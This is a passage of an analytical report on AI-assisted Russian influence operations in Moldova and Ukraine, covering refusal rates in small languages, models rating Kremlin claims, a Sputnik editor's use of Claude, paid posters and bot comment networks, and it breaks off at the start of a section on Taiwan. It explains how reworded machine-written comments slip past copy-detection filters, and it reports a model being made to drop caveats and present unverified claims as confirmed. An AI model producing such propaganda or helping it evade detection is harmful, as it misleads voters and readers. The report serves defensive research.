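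Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages but did not test this. Published results for the leading companies' models mostly omit small languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences in how the model handled harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of which have at least tens of millions of speakers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that "output quality varies by language".

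### Models adapted to Ukrainian and Russian

If weak coverage of a language is the problem, further training on local text might help. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, June 2026) tested whether such training made models more resistant to Russian claims about Ukraine. It compared Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B with three models that other developers had built from it. Lapa and MamayLM (by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT) are adapted to Ukrainian, and Saiga is adapted to Russian.

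The researchers chose ten disputes, including whether Ukrainians are a separate nation, whether the annexation of Crimea was lawful and whether Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha. For each one, a model had to divide 100% between Position A, the internationally recognised account, and Position B, the Russian one. The researchers put each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats. In the "expert" format, the model had to weigh the arguments as a neutral historian would before giving its percentages, while in the conversational format it had to give a short answer. With four models, this produced 240 scores.

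These scores measure how likely a model rates the factual account, not whether it would refuse to write a false one. A model could rate the factual account 95% likely and, if asked, still write an article denying it. But a model that rates a false claim as plausible may be less likely to refuse to write it, and may also repeat it to someone who asks about the news.

In the Russian-language expert format, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. Lapa's answers favoured the Russian position on six of the ten questions. It gave the factual position 30% on whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", while Saiga gave it 95%. The two models listed similar facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical views.

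The gaps between models also depended on the language of the question. In the expert format, Lapa scored below the four-model average by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. Saiga scored above it by 5.5 points in English, 7 in Ukrainian and 9 in Russian. However, the average includes Lapa, whose low scores make the other models look better. Comparing each model directly with Gemma avoids this problem. In Russian, Lapa scored 19.5 points lower than Gemma, while MamayLM and Saiga scored 7.5 and 8 points higher.

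Kamińska and Klynina conclude that a model's cultural orientation does not guarantee resistance, and their results support this. One of the two Ukrainian models did better than Gemma in that condition and the other did worse, so the results do not show that adapting a model to Ukrainian makes it less resistant. They suggest that Lapa's training relied on literary and everyday Ukrainian, whereas Saiga's may have included Russian-language writing that rebuts these claims. This is a guess, since they did not examine either model's training data.

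The percentages also depended on the format. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the factual position 75% in the conversational format and 35% in the expert one. It gave the 35% right after writing that the evidence for the factual position was much stronger. The models agreed more on well-documented subjects. All four gave the factual position on Crimea 75% in the Russian expert format, and Lapa never gave the factual position on Bucha less than 60%.

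### Whether weak language skills protect small languages

A model that never refuses in a language may still be useless to an operator if it writes the language badly. In the earlier cost formula, the usable share is *p* = *c* × *u*, where *c* is the share of requests with which the model complies and *u* is the share of the resulting texts good enough to publish. To use invented numbers, if a model complies with 70% of requests in English and half the texts are usable, *p* is 35%. If it complies with every request in a smaller language but only 15% of the texts are usable, *p* is 15%, below the break-even point of 20% in the earlier example. The formula overstates what refusals cost the operator, because refusals don't need careful review.

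Most refusal tests do not measure *u*, and some fail to separate it from *c*. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined models' harmless answers. Its four smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), identified the goal of 99.2% of requests in English but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. In an audit of 200 of these models' harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% avoided the language or were unusable. The smaller models gave harmful answers less often in the lower-resource languages than in English (53% against 64%), but poor comprehension could explain much of that apparent safety.

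Models can also refuse harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, found that an old Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. When a model refuses that many harmless requests, a high refusal rate for harmful ones is only weak evidence that it recognizes harm.

A model's inability to write usable text in a language offers some protection, but perhaps not for long. *Disentangling Language Effects* found that in larger models, most harmless answers in every language were genuine refusals, and unusable text was much rarer. As models improve, deliberate refusals might therefore replace this accidental protection. But an operator can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, and would still benefit from its better writing.

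Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, warn against treating small languages simply as a protective barrier. Models trained on little data in a language write it poorly, which may limit fully automated campaigns, but the lack of data also weakens the tools that platforms and fact-checkers use to catch such campaigns. They call this a "double asymmetry". Operators can also work in a dominant regional or colonial language, or recruit local people who write well.

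The paper is a risk analysis and does not test this argument, but Llama Guard's results in Igbo fit the part about defences. The argument about local writers also seems sound, though it assumes that the operator needs them. Schroeder and colleagues themselves caution that grammatical text is not necessarily persuasive in a particular political and cultural setting. A small language may therefore still make a campaign more expensive, even if the model never refuses.

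## Moldova's 2025 election

Moldova is a small country, but its two main languages are widely spoken elsewhere. Most Moldovans speak Romanian, as do about 19 million people in Romania. *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, cites a census figure that 15.3% of Moldovans have Russian as their main language, and adds that most other citizens speak it fluently. Propagandists can therefore reach most of the country in Russian, which language models have written well for years.

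On 28 September 2025 Moldovans elected a new parliament. A year earlier they re-elected President Maia Sandu with about 55% of the vote and approved, by less than one percentage point, a constitutional commitment to join the European Union. Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) aimed to complete accession by 2030 and needed to keep its majority to do so. Recorded Future called the vote effectively Moscow's "last chance" to slow or stop accession. Russia has troops in Transnistria, a breakaway region in the east. Moldovans living abroad lean heavily towards Sandu and cast about a fifth of the votes in October 2024. Pro-Russian outlets spent much of the 2025 campaign alleging that PAS would rig the ballots cast abroad.

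PAS won just over half the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, down from 63 in 2021. The pro-Russian Patriotic Bloc came second with about 24%. Russia denied interfering.

### The Sputnik Moldova desk

Sputnik is a Russian state news service that the EU sanctioned in 2022. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed four accounts whose users used Claude to produce content for Russian state media. One user was the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian.

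Much of that source material was ordinary journalism. Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026) describes one example, a poll about Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator Romanians overthrew in 1989. The poll went from Bucharest to Sputnik and then to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. A genuine poll can still make good propaganda if an editor chooses it because it makes a neighbouring EU member look nostalgic for dictatorship. A model that refuses to write falsehoods would have no reason to refuse to help with this.

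Anthropic says that the editor amplified "fabricated, defamatory claims" about Sandu before the vote, but does not say what the claims were or make clear whether Claude wrote them. In its account of the case, Anthropic writes that the editor amplified the claims, but in its introduction it writes that Russian state media produced them. Colun (2026), in *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit inteligența artificială*, an article for the Moldovan newspaper *Ziarul de Gardă*, took Anthropic to mean that the editor had used Claude for these claims too. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic does not say which user this was.

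Anthropic could read the editor's requests and Claude's drafts, but it had to search public sources for the published text, like any other investigator. In the Moldovan case it reports one exact match, a post with about 2,090 views on the Telegram channel Sputnik Moldova 2.0. It also found headlines on RIA Novosti that differed slightly from Claude's. Because editors revise their copy, a search for identical text will miss articles Claude drafted, and a looser search will include articles somebody else wrote about the same news.

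Anthropic has high confidence that the users passed Claude's work to state media outlets and that the outlets published it. It could not determine what share of the outlets' output came through Claude, and it gives no count of the Moldovan articles. It judged that Claude let a single staff member produce much more than they could have alone. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate how much work Claude saved without a count of the articles.

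Anthropic reported only operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it did not catch the editor until at least two months after Moldovans voted.

Anthropic did not name the editor, and its account includes no reply from the editor, Sputnik or RIA Novosti. Mediafax and Colun relied on Anthropic for the story, so their articles do not confirm it independently.

### How one source came to look like several

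The editor's articles fed what Anthropic calls a false verification loop. It worked like this:

1. A Romanian or Moldovan newspaper, pollster or politician published something, usually in Romanian.
2. The editor had Claude turn it into a Russian article with a suitable slant.
3. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel posted the article.
4. RIA Novosti ran the same story under a slightly different headline.
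5. Other pro-Kremlin publications, Russian and Moldovan, repeated it.

A reader who sees the story in three places might assume that three newsrooms checked it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader thinks an outlet is four times as likely to run a story if it is true as if it is false. If three outlets checked the story separately, the reader's odds that it is true should rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If all three ran copies of one article, the odds should rise by a factor of 4 at most, and not at all if the first outlet prints whatever suits it. The loop works on readers who treat the copies as independent reports, and translation and new headlines make the copying harder to spot.

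Russian outlets spread false stories without any visible use of a language model. *Incident Alert 0088* (Tibrigan, 2025) describes one that appeared on two obscure foreign websites, on RIA Novosti and several other Russian news sites, and on Telegram channels including Sputnik's. A Russian member of parliament also posted it. The Moldovan Presidency denied the story.

A new website called REST took the same approach. Moldova's state Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation described it in *Tactici, tehnici și proceduri de manipulare folosite de Rusia* (2025). REST presented itself as an independent investigative outlet, and TASS, another Russian state agency, cited one of its attacks on Moldova very soon after it appeared, then later deleted the reference. The Centre found that the site's image files still contained the path of their original folder, which was named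 after Rybar, a sanctioned Russian military media project. The Centre believes that REST's operators wanted Moldovans to read its stories as foreign news, and that they turned to audiences abroad once Moldovan officials and journalists had exposed the site. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025), by researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also linked REST to Rybar and found that reposts had pushed one REST video past three million views on TikTok.

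Claude's contribution to the loop was therefore modest. It translated and reframed the news quickly, while Sputnik and RIA Novosti supplied the channels, the readers and the appearance of separate newsrooms.

### Paid posters with ChatGPT

For an investigation published a week before the vote, a BBC reporter joined a propaganda network undercover. In *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*, Marocico and Mirodan (2025) reported that the network offered people money to post pro-Russian propaganda and false stories about PAS. It also paid them to run an illegal opinion poll and to secretly record supporters of the pro-Russian opposition.

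*Russian fake news network wants to influence elections in Moldova*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of the investigation, adds that the reporter and 34 other recruits attended secret online seminars. Organisers taught them to write posts, including with ChatGPT, and wanted the results to look "organic". The posts alleged election fraud and made absurd accusations against Sandu. The coordinator promised up to 3,000 lei (about $170) a month.

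DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes how the network was organised. *Ziarul de Gardă*, which had also infiltrated the network, put the number of recruits at about 200 by August, though some did nothing. Russian-speaking "curators" set tasks through Telegram bots, released video tutorials during the day and held an audio call every evening at eight. Recruits had a daily quota of posts or comments, and sent in links to get paid. They had to reword each message to make the campaign harder to detect, but copy the hashtags exactly. Curators deliberately misspelled some hashtags to track how far a message had spread.

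Language models can easily reword one message many times, and the BBC's reporter saw the organisers recommend one to recruits. Nobody has shown how many recruits followed the advice. DFRLab analysed 28,708 posts from 253 accounts but did not mention ChatGPT.

The recruits' pay suggests that text was a small part of what the organisers were buying. The network published 12,655 posts between July and late September. If all 200 recruits had earned the full 3,000 lei a month for three months, each post would have cost about 140 lei, or $8. That is an upper limit, since many recruits were idle and some of the money paid for comments and other tasks. Even a tenth of that, 80 cents, is more than the 44 cents that Musser estimated for a post from a Russian troll farm. The organisers were also paying for accounts run by people who lived in Moldova and spoke like Moldovans, which a chatbot subscription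 could not have given them.

### Storm-1516, Matryoshka and other campaigns

For most of the other operations, the evidence that a model wrote the text is much weaker. Storm-1516 spread false corruption stories about the Moldovan government. In *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views*, Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 17.7 million views of these stories on X and 2,842 posts across the internet. These figures show how widely the stories spread but not who or what wrote them.

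The claim about machine-written text concerns the websites around Storm-1516. On 23 September 2025, five days before the vote, the Centre noticed that a Telegram channel posing as Moldovan had cited two unfamiliar news sites. Analysts looked for other sites with the same headlines, then for domains on the same servers. They found 258 domains, all registered in July and August and publishing in Romanian. Several shared a security certificate, which suggests a single administrator.

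The Centre concluded that the sites were a Romanian-language branch of CopyCop, partly because they carried articles taken from local or Russian media and reworded with AI. It did not explain how it recognised the rewording, so the use of AI remains an inference. The Centre also argued that Moldova had faced a more aggressive campaign than the United States, Canada and France, because a comparable CopyCop network aimed at those countries had only 200 sites. But domains are cheap, and sites at most three months old can't have built up much of a readership. The Centre itself thought the operators meant to keep using them after the election.

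Matryoshka, which Recorded Future and the EEAS call Operation Overload, forges news reports under the logos of real media. Maitland, Roache and Lee (2025), in *Russia’s Latest Target*, found 39 such forgeries about Moldova between mid-April and mid-July 2025, imitating 23 outlets. One video with a BBC logo falsely claimed that the investigative group Bellingcat had caught Sandu helping a secret mistress steal $24 million. Another used the American Psychological Association's logo to call Sandu a drug addict. NewsGuard counted no Matryoshka claims about Moldova in the previous year, whereas the Centre says the operation has been constantly active there since September 2023. The two presumably monitor different channels.

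Matryoshka certainly used AI, but the documented use is for generating audio. In July 2025, Recorded Future found videos in which the Moldovan government's spokesman, Daniel Vodă, appeared to rebut some of the operation's own fake investigations. The operators had added AI-generated audio to real press footage. An official denial can make an accusation seem important, so the fake rebuttals helped promote the fake investigations. The videos don't show whether a person or a language model wrote the spokesman's lines.

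The same difficulty arises with Operation Undercut, which Recorded Future attributes to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company. The operation's TikTok accounts posed as Romanian speakers and used synthetic presenters from a commercial video service. And DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova’s local political discourse* (2025) infers that 39 Telegram channels named after Moldovan regions used AI and automated tools. It links the channels to Ilan Shor, a fugitive pro-Russian Moldovan politician whom the paid posters had also promoted.

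| Operation | Audience figure | Evidence that a model wrote text |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik Moldova desk | About 2,090 views of one matched post | Documented in Anthropic's own records |
| Paid posters | 55.4 million views on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram | Training with ChatGPT documented; amount of text unknown |
| Storm-1516 and CopyCop | 17.7 million views on X | Inferred for the websites |
| Matryoshka | Nearly 2 million views on Telegram | None for text; AI-generated audio documented |
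| Operation Undercut | Over 113,000 views of one TikTok video | None for text; synthetic presenters documented |
| Regional Telegram channels | Over 17,000 subscribers | Inferred |

In both documented cases, someone could see how the posts were made, either through the model company's records or by joining the network. Outsiders see only the finished posts, so text generation may have been more common in this campaign than the table suggests.

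Some of the forgeries would have needed little writing anyway. Rusu (2025), in *O amplă campanie de dezinformare fără scrupule o țintește pe Maia Sandu*, traced one false story about Sandu to a fake copy of the website of the American celebrity magazine *OK!*. More than 25 Telegram and X accounts spread it in several languages within six days. The operators needed only one article and put their effort into building the fake site and spreading the story.

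### Whether it changed any votes

Recorded Future reported "limited evidence" that the operations it studied had meaningfully influenced voters, judging mostly by how far their material had spread. It put Undercut and nearly all of Matryoshka's Moldovan output in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. Three articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation, that attacked Sandu reached Category 3. Spread is a reasonable basis for judging operations that hardly anyone saw. The conclusion also runs against the company's commercial interest, since its customers pay to learn about threats.

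However, Recorded Future published that judgement on 3 September, 25 days before the vote, so it could not consider NewsGuard's figures for Storm-1516 or the BBC's findings about the paid posters, which both came out in the last week of the campaign.

In an assessment published five days after the vote, the Centre agreed that the campaign's immediate effect on the election had been limited and that Russia had missed its electoral goal. But it concluded that the campaign had done strategic damage to the resilience of Moldova's institutions. It cited lower trust in elections, discredited electoral authorities, pressure on journalists, and a volume of material meant to overwhelm the state's ability to respond.

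The last of these is the easiest to believe, because the Centre had archived 360 separate cases of information manipulation between October 2024 and August 2025, and each one took up somebody's time. The claim about trust would need evidence from repeated surveys, but the Centre gives counts of accounts, shares and interactions, such as 1,347 inauthentic TikTok accounts. It also put "potential impact" and "observed effects" in one list, without separating what had happened from what might. The Centre exists to counter disinformation and has some reason to stress the danger, although it did not go as far as claiming that Russia nearly swung the election.

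PAS might have won by more without the propaganda, so its victory does not show that the propaganda had no effect. The party won 55 seats and needed 51 to govern alone, so the propaganda would have had to reduce its total by another five seats to end its majority. Propaganda may explain some of the eight seats PAS lost after 2021, but voters also had inflation and energy prices to complain about. Russia also used other methods, which makes the effect of propaganda harder to isolate. Recorded Future cites an estimate that Shor's organisation moved $15 million into Moldova in 2024 to bribe 130,000 voters. According to UNN, Moldova's police chief said that Shor's campaigns had relied mainly on money in 2024 and on disinformation in 2025.

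The view counts don't show how many Moldovans the posts reached. BBC News (2025), introducing its film about the paid posters, said the network's posts had been viewed more than 20 million times, while DFRLab counted 55.4 million views. These figures are compatible because the BBC had identified 90 accounts and DFRLab 253, which is about 220,000 views per account in both cases. DFRLab's total averages only about 1,900 views per post, and the same few thousand people may have watched many of the posts. Many of the 17.7 million views on X probably came from abroad, since Moldovans mainly use Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

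For the Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank, Martinescu and Dima (2026) collected about 5,200 posts from June to September 2025 in *A Data Driven Analysis*. They tagged about 3,600 as disinformation or coordinated influence, but they had searched for suspicious material, so the proportion doesn't show how common such content was in Moldovan political discussion. More than 3,000 of the posts were on Telegram, where stories often started. The 217 TikTok posts drew more views in total, 17.8 million compared with Telegram's 13.7 million. The Telegram posts averaged roughly 4,500 views each, about twice as many as the one Sputnik post that Anthropic matched.

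Martinescu and Dima do not treat view counts as a measure of audience behaviour, because bots, paid promotion and opaque algorithms inflate them and platforms count views in ways that outsiders cannot reconcile. They also found Russian-linked channels posting near-identical messages in Romanian, French, German and English. Either a language model or a person could easily have translated these messages, and they do not establish which did.

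No one has isolated the effect of the machine-written text. That would require comparing Moldovans who saw it with similar people who did not, or at least knowing which posts a model wrote.

The operators kept working after losing. In *Information Manipulation and Democratic Resilience* (2026), the Centre describes a network of 119 fake TikTok accounts that became active immediately after the vote. By the end of December 2025, it had published 5,588 posts, which drew about 50 million views. The Centre says most of the content was AI-generated but does not separate text from video. The posts focused on prices, wages and pensions, which the Centre acknowledges were real problems, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct.

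## Automated comments in occupied and wartime Ukraine

An operation that writes comments can reach people by replying to posts on channels they already follow, whereas one that publishes articles has to find its own readers. Commenting suits Telegram, a messaging app that many Ukrainians and Russians use for news. Telegram has no home feed to show people posts from unfamiliar channels, so a new channel starts with no audience, but a new account can comment on a popular channel straight away.

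DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) examines automated comments in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. DFRLab wrote it with OpenMinds, a company that counters foreign influence campaigns and works with more than 30 governments and organisations, including the Ukrainian government.

### How the researchers found the accounts

The researchers began with 110 Telegram channels that had open comment sections, most of them serving occupied parts of the Kherson, Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions. They downloaded 2.9 million comments posted between 1 January 2024 and 1 April 2025. They then looked for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated the same text, especially text that other accounts were also posting. They classed 3,634 accounts as bots, or accounts run by software. These accounts posted 96,684 of the comments, about 3%.

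The researchers then searched for the same accounts in an archive of 4,500 other channels, mostly based in Russia, and found 144 more channels from the occupied regions, including Crimea and Luhansk. This brought the total number of bot comments on channels from the occupied regions to 316,790.

The profiles also looked odd. Few had photographs, and some paired a man's name with a woman's picture. Display names changed, but the handles stayed the same and were often random strings of letters. One account was "Maria Gorbunova" in December 2024 and "Xaro. T" by May 2025. On 3 September 2024, 124 of the accounts stopped posting, presumably because Telegram had removed them. Another 159 started posting on 5 and 6 September.

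The evidence that a language model wrote the comments is weaker. Some comments were grammatical but absurd, and a few criticised Russia by accident. The researchers took this as a sign of machine-written text that nobody had proofread. They don't name a model, and bad machine translation could produce similar sentences.

Only about a third of the comments (106,598) were unique, partly because repeating text was one of the criteria for including an account. The researchers would probably have missed an account that posted moderately and never repeated itself, something a language model makes easy. They give no error rate for identifying bots. The 0.96 score they report, where 1.00 is perfect, is for a classifier that separated pro-Russian comments from others.

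### Different messages for different audiences

The researchers sorted the comments into 69 themes. They labelled a sample of 3,450 by hand, then used keywords and GPT-4 to help label the rest. The largest theme on occupied-territory channels was criticism of President Zelensky and the Ukrainian leadership, with 48,044 comments, or about 15%. Ten themes about local life, such as aid, roads, schools, medical care and electricity, together made up about a quarter. Of these, 9,591 comments were about restoring the water supply. Many occupied areas still have serious problems with water and power, and the comments seem to have been meant to calm people down.

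The same accounts used nearly the same themes on channels based in Russia, but pro-Russian messages were almost twice as common on the occupied-territory channels. Bursts of comments on the Russian channels tended to follow events, such as the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024 or Ukraine's offensive in the Kursk region that summer. On the occupied-territory channels, most bursts came when the operators launched a campaign, as in late May 2024, when the bots began saying how grateful residents were to Vladimir Putin.

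The study has no separate figures for the rest of Ukraine. The nearest comparison is DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024), which analysed more than 580,000 comments from suspicious accounts. The accounts' claims about Ukraine were mostly threats and bad news: the army would soon conscript women or 18-year-olds, the economy would collapse, and refugees would return only if Zelensky signed a peace agreement with Russia. Comments in Ukrainian appeared under posts by Ukrainian news outlets, charities, politicians and the armed forces. But many of the Russian-language comments were on channels that already favoured Russia, where they can't have changed many minds.

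### Why searching for copied text fails

The accounts in the 2024 study were easy to connect because they posted identical comments. DFRLab took 11 comments from the most active account and found 247 exact copies, posted by 163 accounts. One sentence accusing Zelensky of living off Western money appeared 99 times, on channels ranging from "This is Rostov" to "Sanya in Florida".

A language model can word each comment differently and fit it to the post. *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans*, dev.ua's summary of a study by the news site Ukrainska Pravda, describes software that detects new posts, matches each one to a theme from a list and publishes suitable comments. Choosing the right theme is apparently the hard part. This description was presumably reconstructed from the comments themselves.

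Suppose someone wants to promote a new bakery on Mill Street by commenting on a town's news channel. A copied advertisement would be easy to find. These invented comments would not be:

| Post | Comment |
|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Wet again, but the new bakery was worth the walk. |
| Bus timetable | At least the 14 stops by that lovely new bakery now. |
| Football result | Lost 3–0. Thank goodness for fresh rolls from Mill Street. |

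One simple filter counts the distinct words that two comments share and divides by the total number of distinct words in the pair. The first two comments share "the", "new" and "bakery" out of 17 distinct words, a score of 18%. The third shares no words with either. A filter that flags scores above 80% would miss all three. Lowering the threshold to 15% would catch the first two, but it would also flag many comments from real customers who mentioned the new bakery.

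The campaign could still be detected from the accounts' behavior. Perhaps all three were created in the same week, comment within a minute of every new post, and mention the bakery whatever the subject. An enthusiastic customer might do one of these things, but three strangers are unlikely to do all of them.

OpenMinds and DFRLab found that the bots posted at much the same hours as real users, so time of day no longer distinguishes them, but posting speed still can. On 11 May 2024, one account posted 1,391 comments on 65 channels in 14 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds. It covered 40 of the 69 themes and adapted its replies to earlier messages, whereas most bots in the study ignored other commenters.

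Patterns over longer periods may also help identify automated comments. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* that the monitoring company LetsData could still see the networks' usual weekly pattern after strikes on three Yandex data centres. Account histories are another clue. Many of the suspicious Facebook accounts in the 2024 study were created on 16 or 17 September that year and had blurred profile pictures.

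A comment's topic can be the most obvious sign that a bot wrote it. OpenMinds studied Moldovan Telegram channels before the 2025 election and, in an analysis that the Kyiv Post reprinted, identified 462 bots that had written 62,229 comments between July and mid-September, 95% of them unique. Under a post about rain in the town of Comrat, all 13 comments came from bots, and all tried to connect the rain to President Sandu. One complained that she "even controls the weather". Another bot left 2,815 comments under a single post about Sandu's visit to Italy. Of these, 2,620 were unique, so a search for copies would have missed most of them, though anyone scrolling through the comments would have noticed the flood.

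Three-quarters of the Moldovan bots were also active on Russian and Ukrainian channels, and eight had appeared on channels from the occupied territories. dev.ua interprets the rise in unique comments from one-third to 95% as progress by the bot farms. That is probably right, but the two figures come from different campaigns, and the earlier study selected accounts partly because they repeated themselves.

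### What OpenAI could see

In February 2026 OpenAI, which can see its users' requests, closed accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media project also connected to the REST website in Moldova. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI blocks Kremlin-linked propaganda network using ChatGPT* (2026), the users had generated posts and comments, some meant to look as if they came from other parts of the world. Nasha Niva's *Blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian Z-channel "Rybar"* (2026) reports that the texts were in Russian, English and Spanish and appeared on Rybar's own accounts and dozens of others on X and Telegram.

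OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another group of users, very likely in Russia, who promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. They wrote their requests in Russian but asked for most of the comments in English, without linguistic clues to their origin. Some comments replied to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, typically asking them to follow the institute. Most of the group's social media posts got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale.

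That campaign confirms that Russian operators use a hosted model for this kind of work, but it was aimed at Western readers, so it isn't evidence of who writes the comments in occupied Ukraine. The model is unlikely to refuse such work, because a request for a friendly reply to a newsletter looks innocent. OpenAI says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request on its own.

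### How a minority can look like a majority

Fake comments can make an opinion look popular, which DFRLab calls "manufacturing consensus", a term from the researcher Samuel Woolley. This may encourage people who share the opinion to speak, while others keep quiet.

The number of comments this takes depends on how busy the discussion is. Suppose a post has *n* real comments and a share *m* of them support the operator's view. If the operator adds *b* supporting comments, they and the real supporters form a majority when

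*b* > *n*(1 − 2*m*)

Bots can create a supportive majority much more easily on quiet channels. With ten real comments, two of them supportive, an operator needs only seven supportive bot comments to create a majority. With a thousand real comments and the same share of support, the operator needs more than 600. One Moldovan post with fewer than 400 views attracted 95 bot comments, and bots wrote more than half of all comments on 16 of the Moldovan channels.

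In *Фабрика суспільної думки*, a study for the data-journalism site Texty, Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov and colleagues (2026) analysed 94 million comments posted on 116 Ukrainian political YouTube channels since the start of the full-scale war. They identified 42,000 bots, about 1% of the accounts, which had written more than 8 million comments. The bots were recognisable because they commented first, moved rapidly between channels and repeated the same points. On 56% of the videos, at least one bot comment repeated a Kremlin argument.

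Not every bot was pro-Russian. Some mocked the Russian army, and others promoted a channel by praising it. About a third never posted a comment that met the team's definition of destructive, even though that definition was broad enough to include discrediting the Ukrainian army or state institutions.

*Koncha-Zaspa is to blame for everything* (Romanyshyn, Hadzynska and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, follows one argument through several years of news. Koncha-Zaspa is an area near Kyiv known for the mansions of the rich. When Russian attacks blew up ammunition depots, commenters suggested moving the depots there. During blackouts, they wrote that Koncha-Zaspa never lost power. Like the bakery comments, these began with the day's news and ended by blaming Ukraine's own elite for Russian attacks. The team attributes the campaign to both trolls and bots, so people probably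 wrote some of it.

Estimates of how many comments come from bots vary widely. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence measured comments about NATO on several platforms, including VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The highest estimate comes from Andrii Kovalenko, a Ukrainian counter-disinformation official whose remarks Komersant reported in December 2025.

| Comments covered | Share from bots | Source |
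|---|---|---|
| Telegram channels for occupied areas, January 2024 to April 2025 | About 3% | DFRLab |
| Ukrainian political YouTube since 2022 | 9% to 11% | Romanyshyn and colleagues |
| Moldovan political Telegram, July to September 2025 | 12.8% | Kyiv Post |
| Russian-language VKontakte comments about NATO, November 2023 to May 2024 | About 38% | NATO StratCom COE |
| Ukrainian Telegram channels with over a million followers, 2025 | More than 67% | Komersant |

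The YouTube figure is a range because 8 million out of 94 million is about 9%, while Texty's team puts the share at one in nine, or about 11%. Bots may well concentrate on the largest channels, but Kovalenko's figure is five times what OpenMinds found in Moldova during an election campaign. His figure deserves less weight than the others because no comparable count supports it.

OpenMinds concluded that closing or strictly moderating comments works better than looking for individual bots. One Moldovan channel warned its readers about Kremlin bots and eventually deleted all its old comments. Channels in the occupied territories are less likely to take such steps, because many support the occupation authorities and have little reason to remove praise for them.

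### What residents make of the comments

How these comments affect people living under occupation is unknown. Russia has cut off much of their access to Ukrainian television and websites, and DFRLab notes that contacting outsiders can be dangerous for them. Polls are unreliable because telling a stranger that you oppose Russian rule is risky, so a loyal answer may only mean that the person is being careful.

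Fear also makes the comment sections hard to interpret. If critics stop posting on a Mariupol channel, the bots or the police may have discouraged them. It is also unclear how many of the channel's readers still live in the city.

Indirect evidence from the Moldovan campaign suggests a weak response. The 62,000 comments drew about 14,000 reactions, some of which may have come from other bots. Bots posted links in 3,639 comments to an AI-generated video attacking Sandu, but it had only about 1,400 views by 16 September. The Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day* reports that it had 2,900 by 30 September, two days after the vote. DFRLab calls the propaganda in occupied Ukraine "insidious and unavoidable", but its count of about 3% of comments does not establish that. Residents can also check some of the claims themselves, such as whether they have running water.

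Texty's *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (2026) reports an Indiana University study finding that people overestimate how common bots are and tend to mistake their opponents for bots. Someone in Kyiv could therefore dismiss a neighbour's real anger about conscription. Under occupation, the same suspicion might offer some protection, because a reader who assumes that pro-occupation comments are fake won't mistake them for public opinion.

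The operators may not need to convince residents. The Moscow Times (2025) found fake accounts posing as Ukrainians on the VKontakte pages of occupation authorities, where they praised Russian rule and debated one another. DFRLab suggests that the appearance of local support could help Russia justify keeping the territory. Foreign journalists and officials, who find it hard to ask residents what they think, might be easier to mislead than the residents themselves.

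## Chinese operations aimed at Taiwan

Mandarin is the main language in both China and Taiwan, so a Chinese operator posing as a Taiwanese voter needs no translator. But mainland Chinese write it in Simplified characters and Taiwanese in Traditional ones, and many everyday words differ. These differences used to expose mainland writers, but a language model can now hide most of them.

Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, Associated Press). It sees the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) as pro-independence, while the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), favours closer ties with China. Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation, according to *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local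 elections* (Lee, 2026, Reuters).

### Script and vocabulary as clues

A simple program can convert Simplified characters into Traditional ones, but it leaves the choice of words alone.

| Meaning | Mainland word | Same word in Traditional characters | Usual word in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 视频 | 視頻 | 影片 |
| Quality | 质量 | 質量 | 品質 |
| Potato | 土豆 | 土豆 | 馬鈴薯 |

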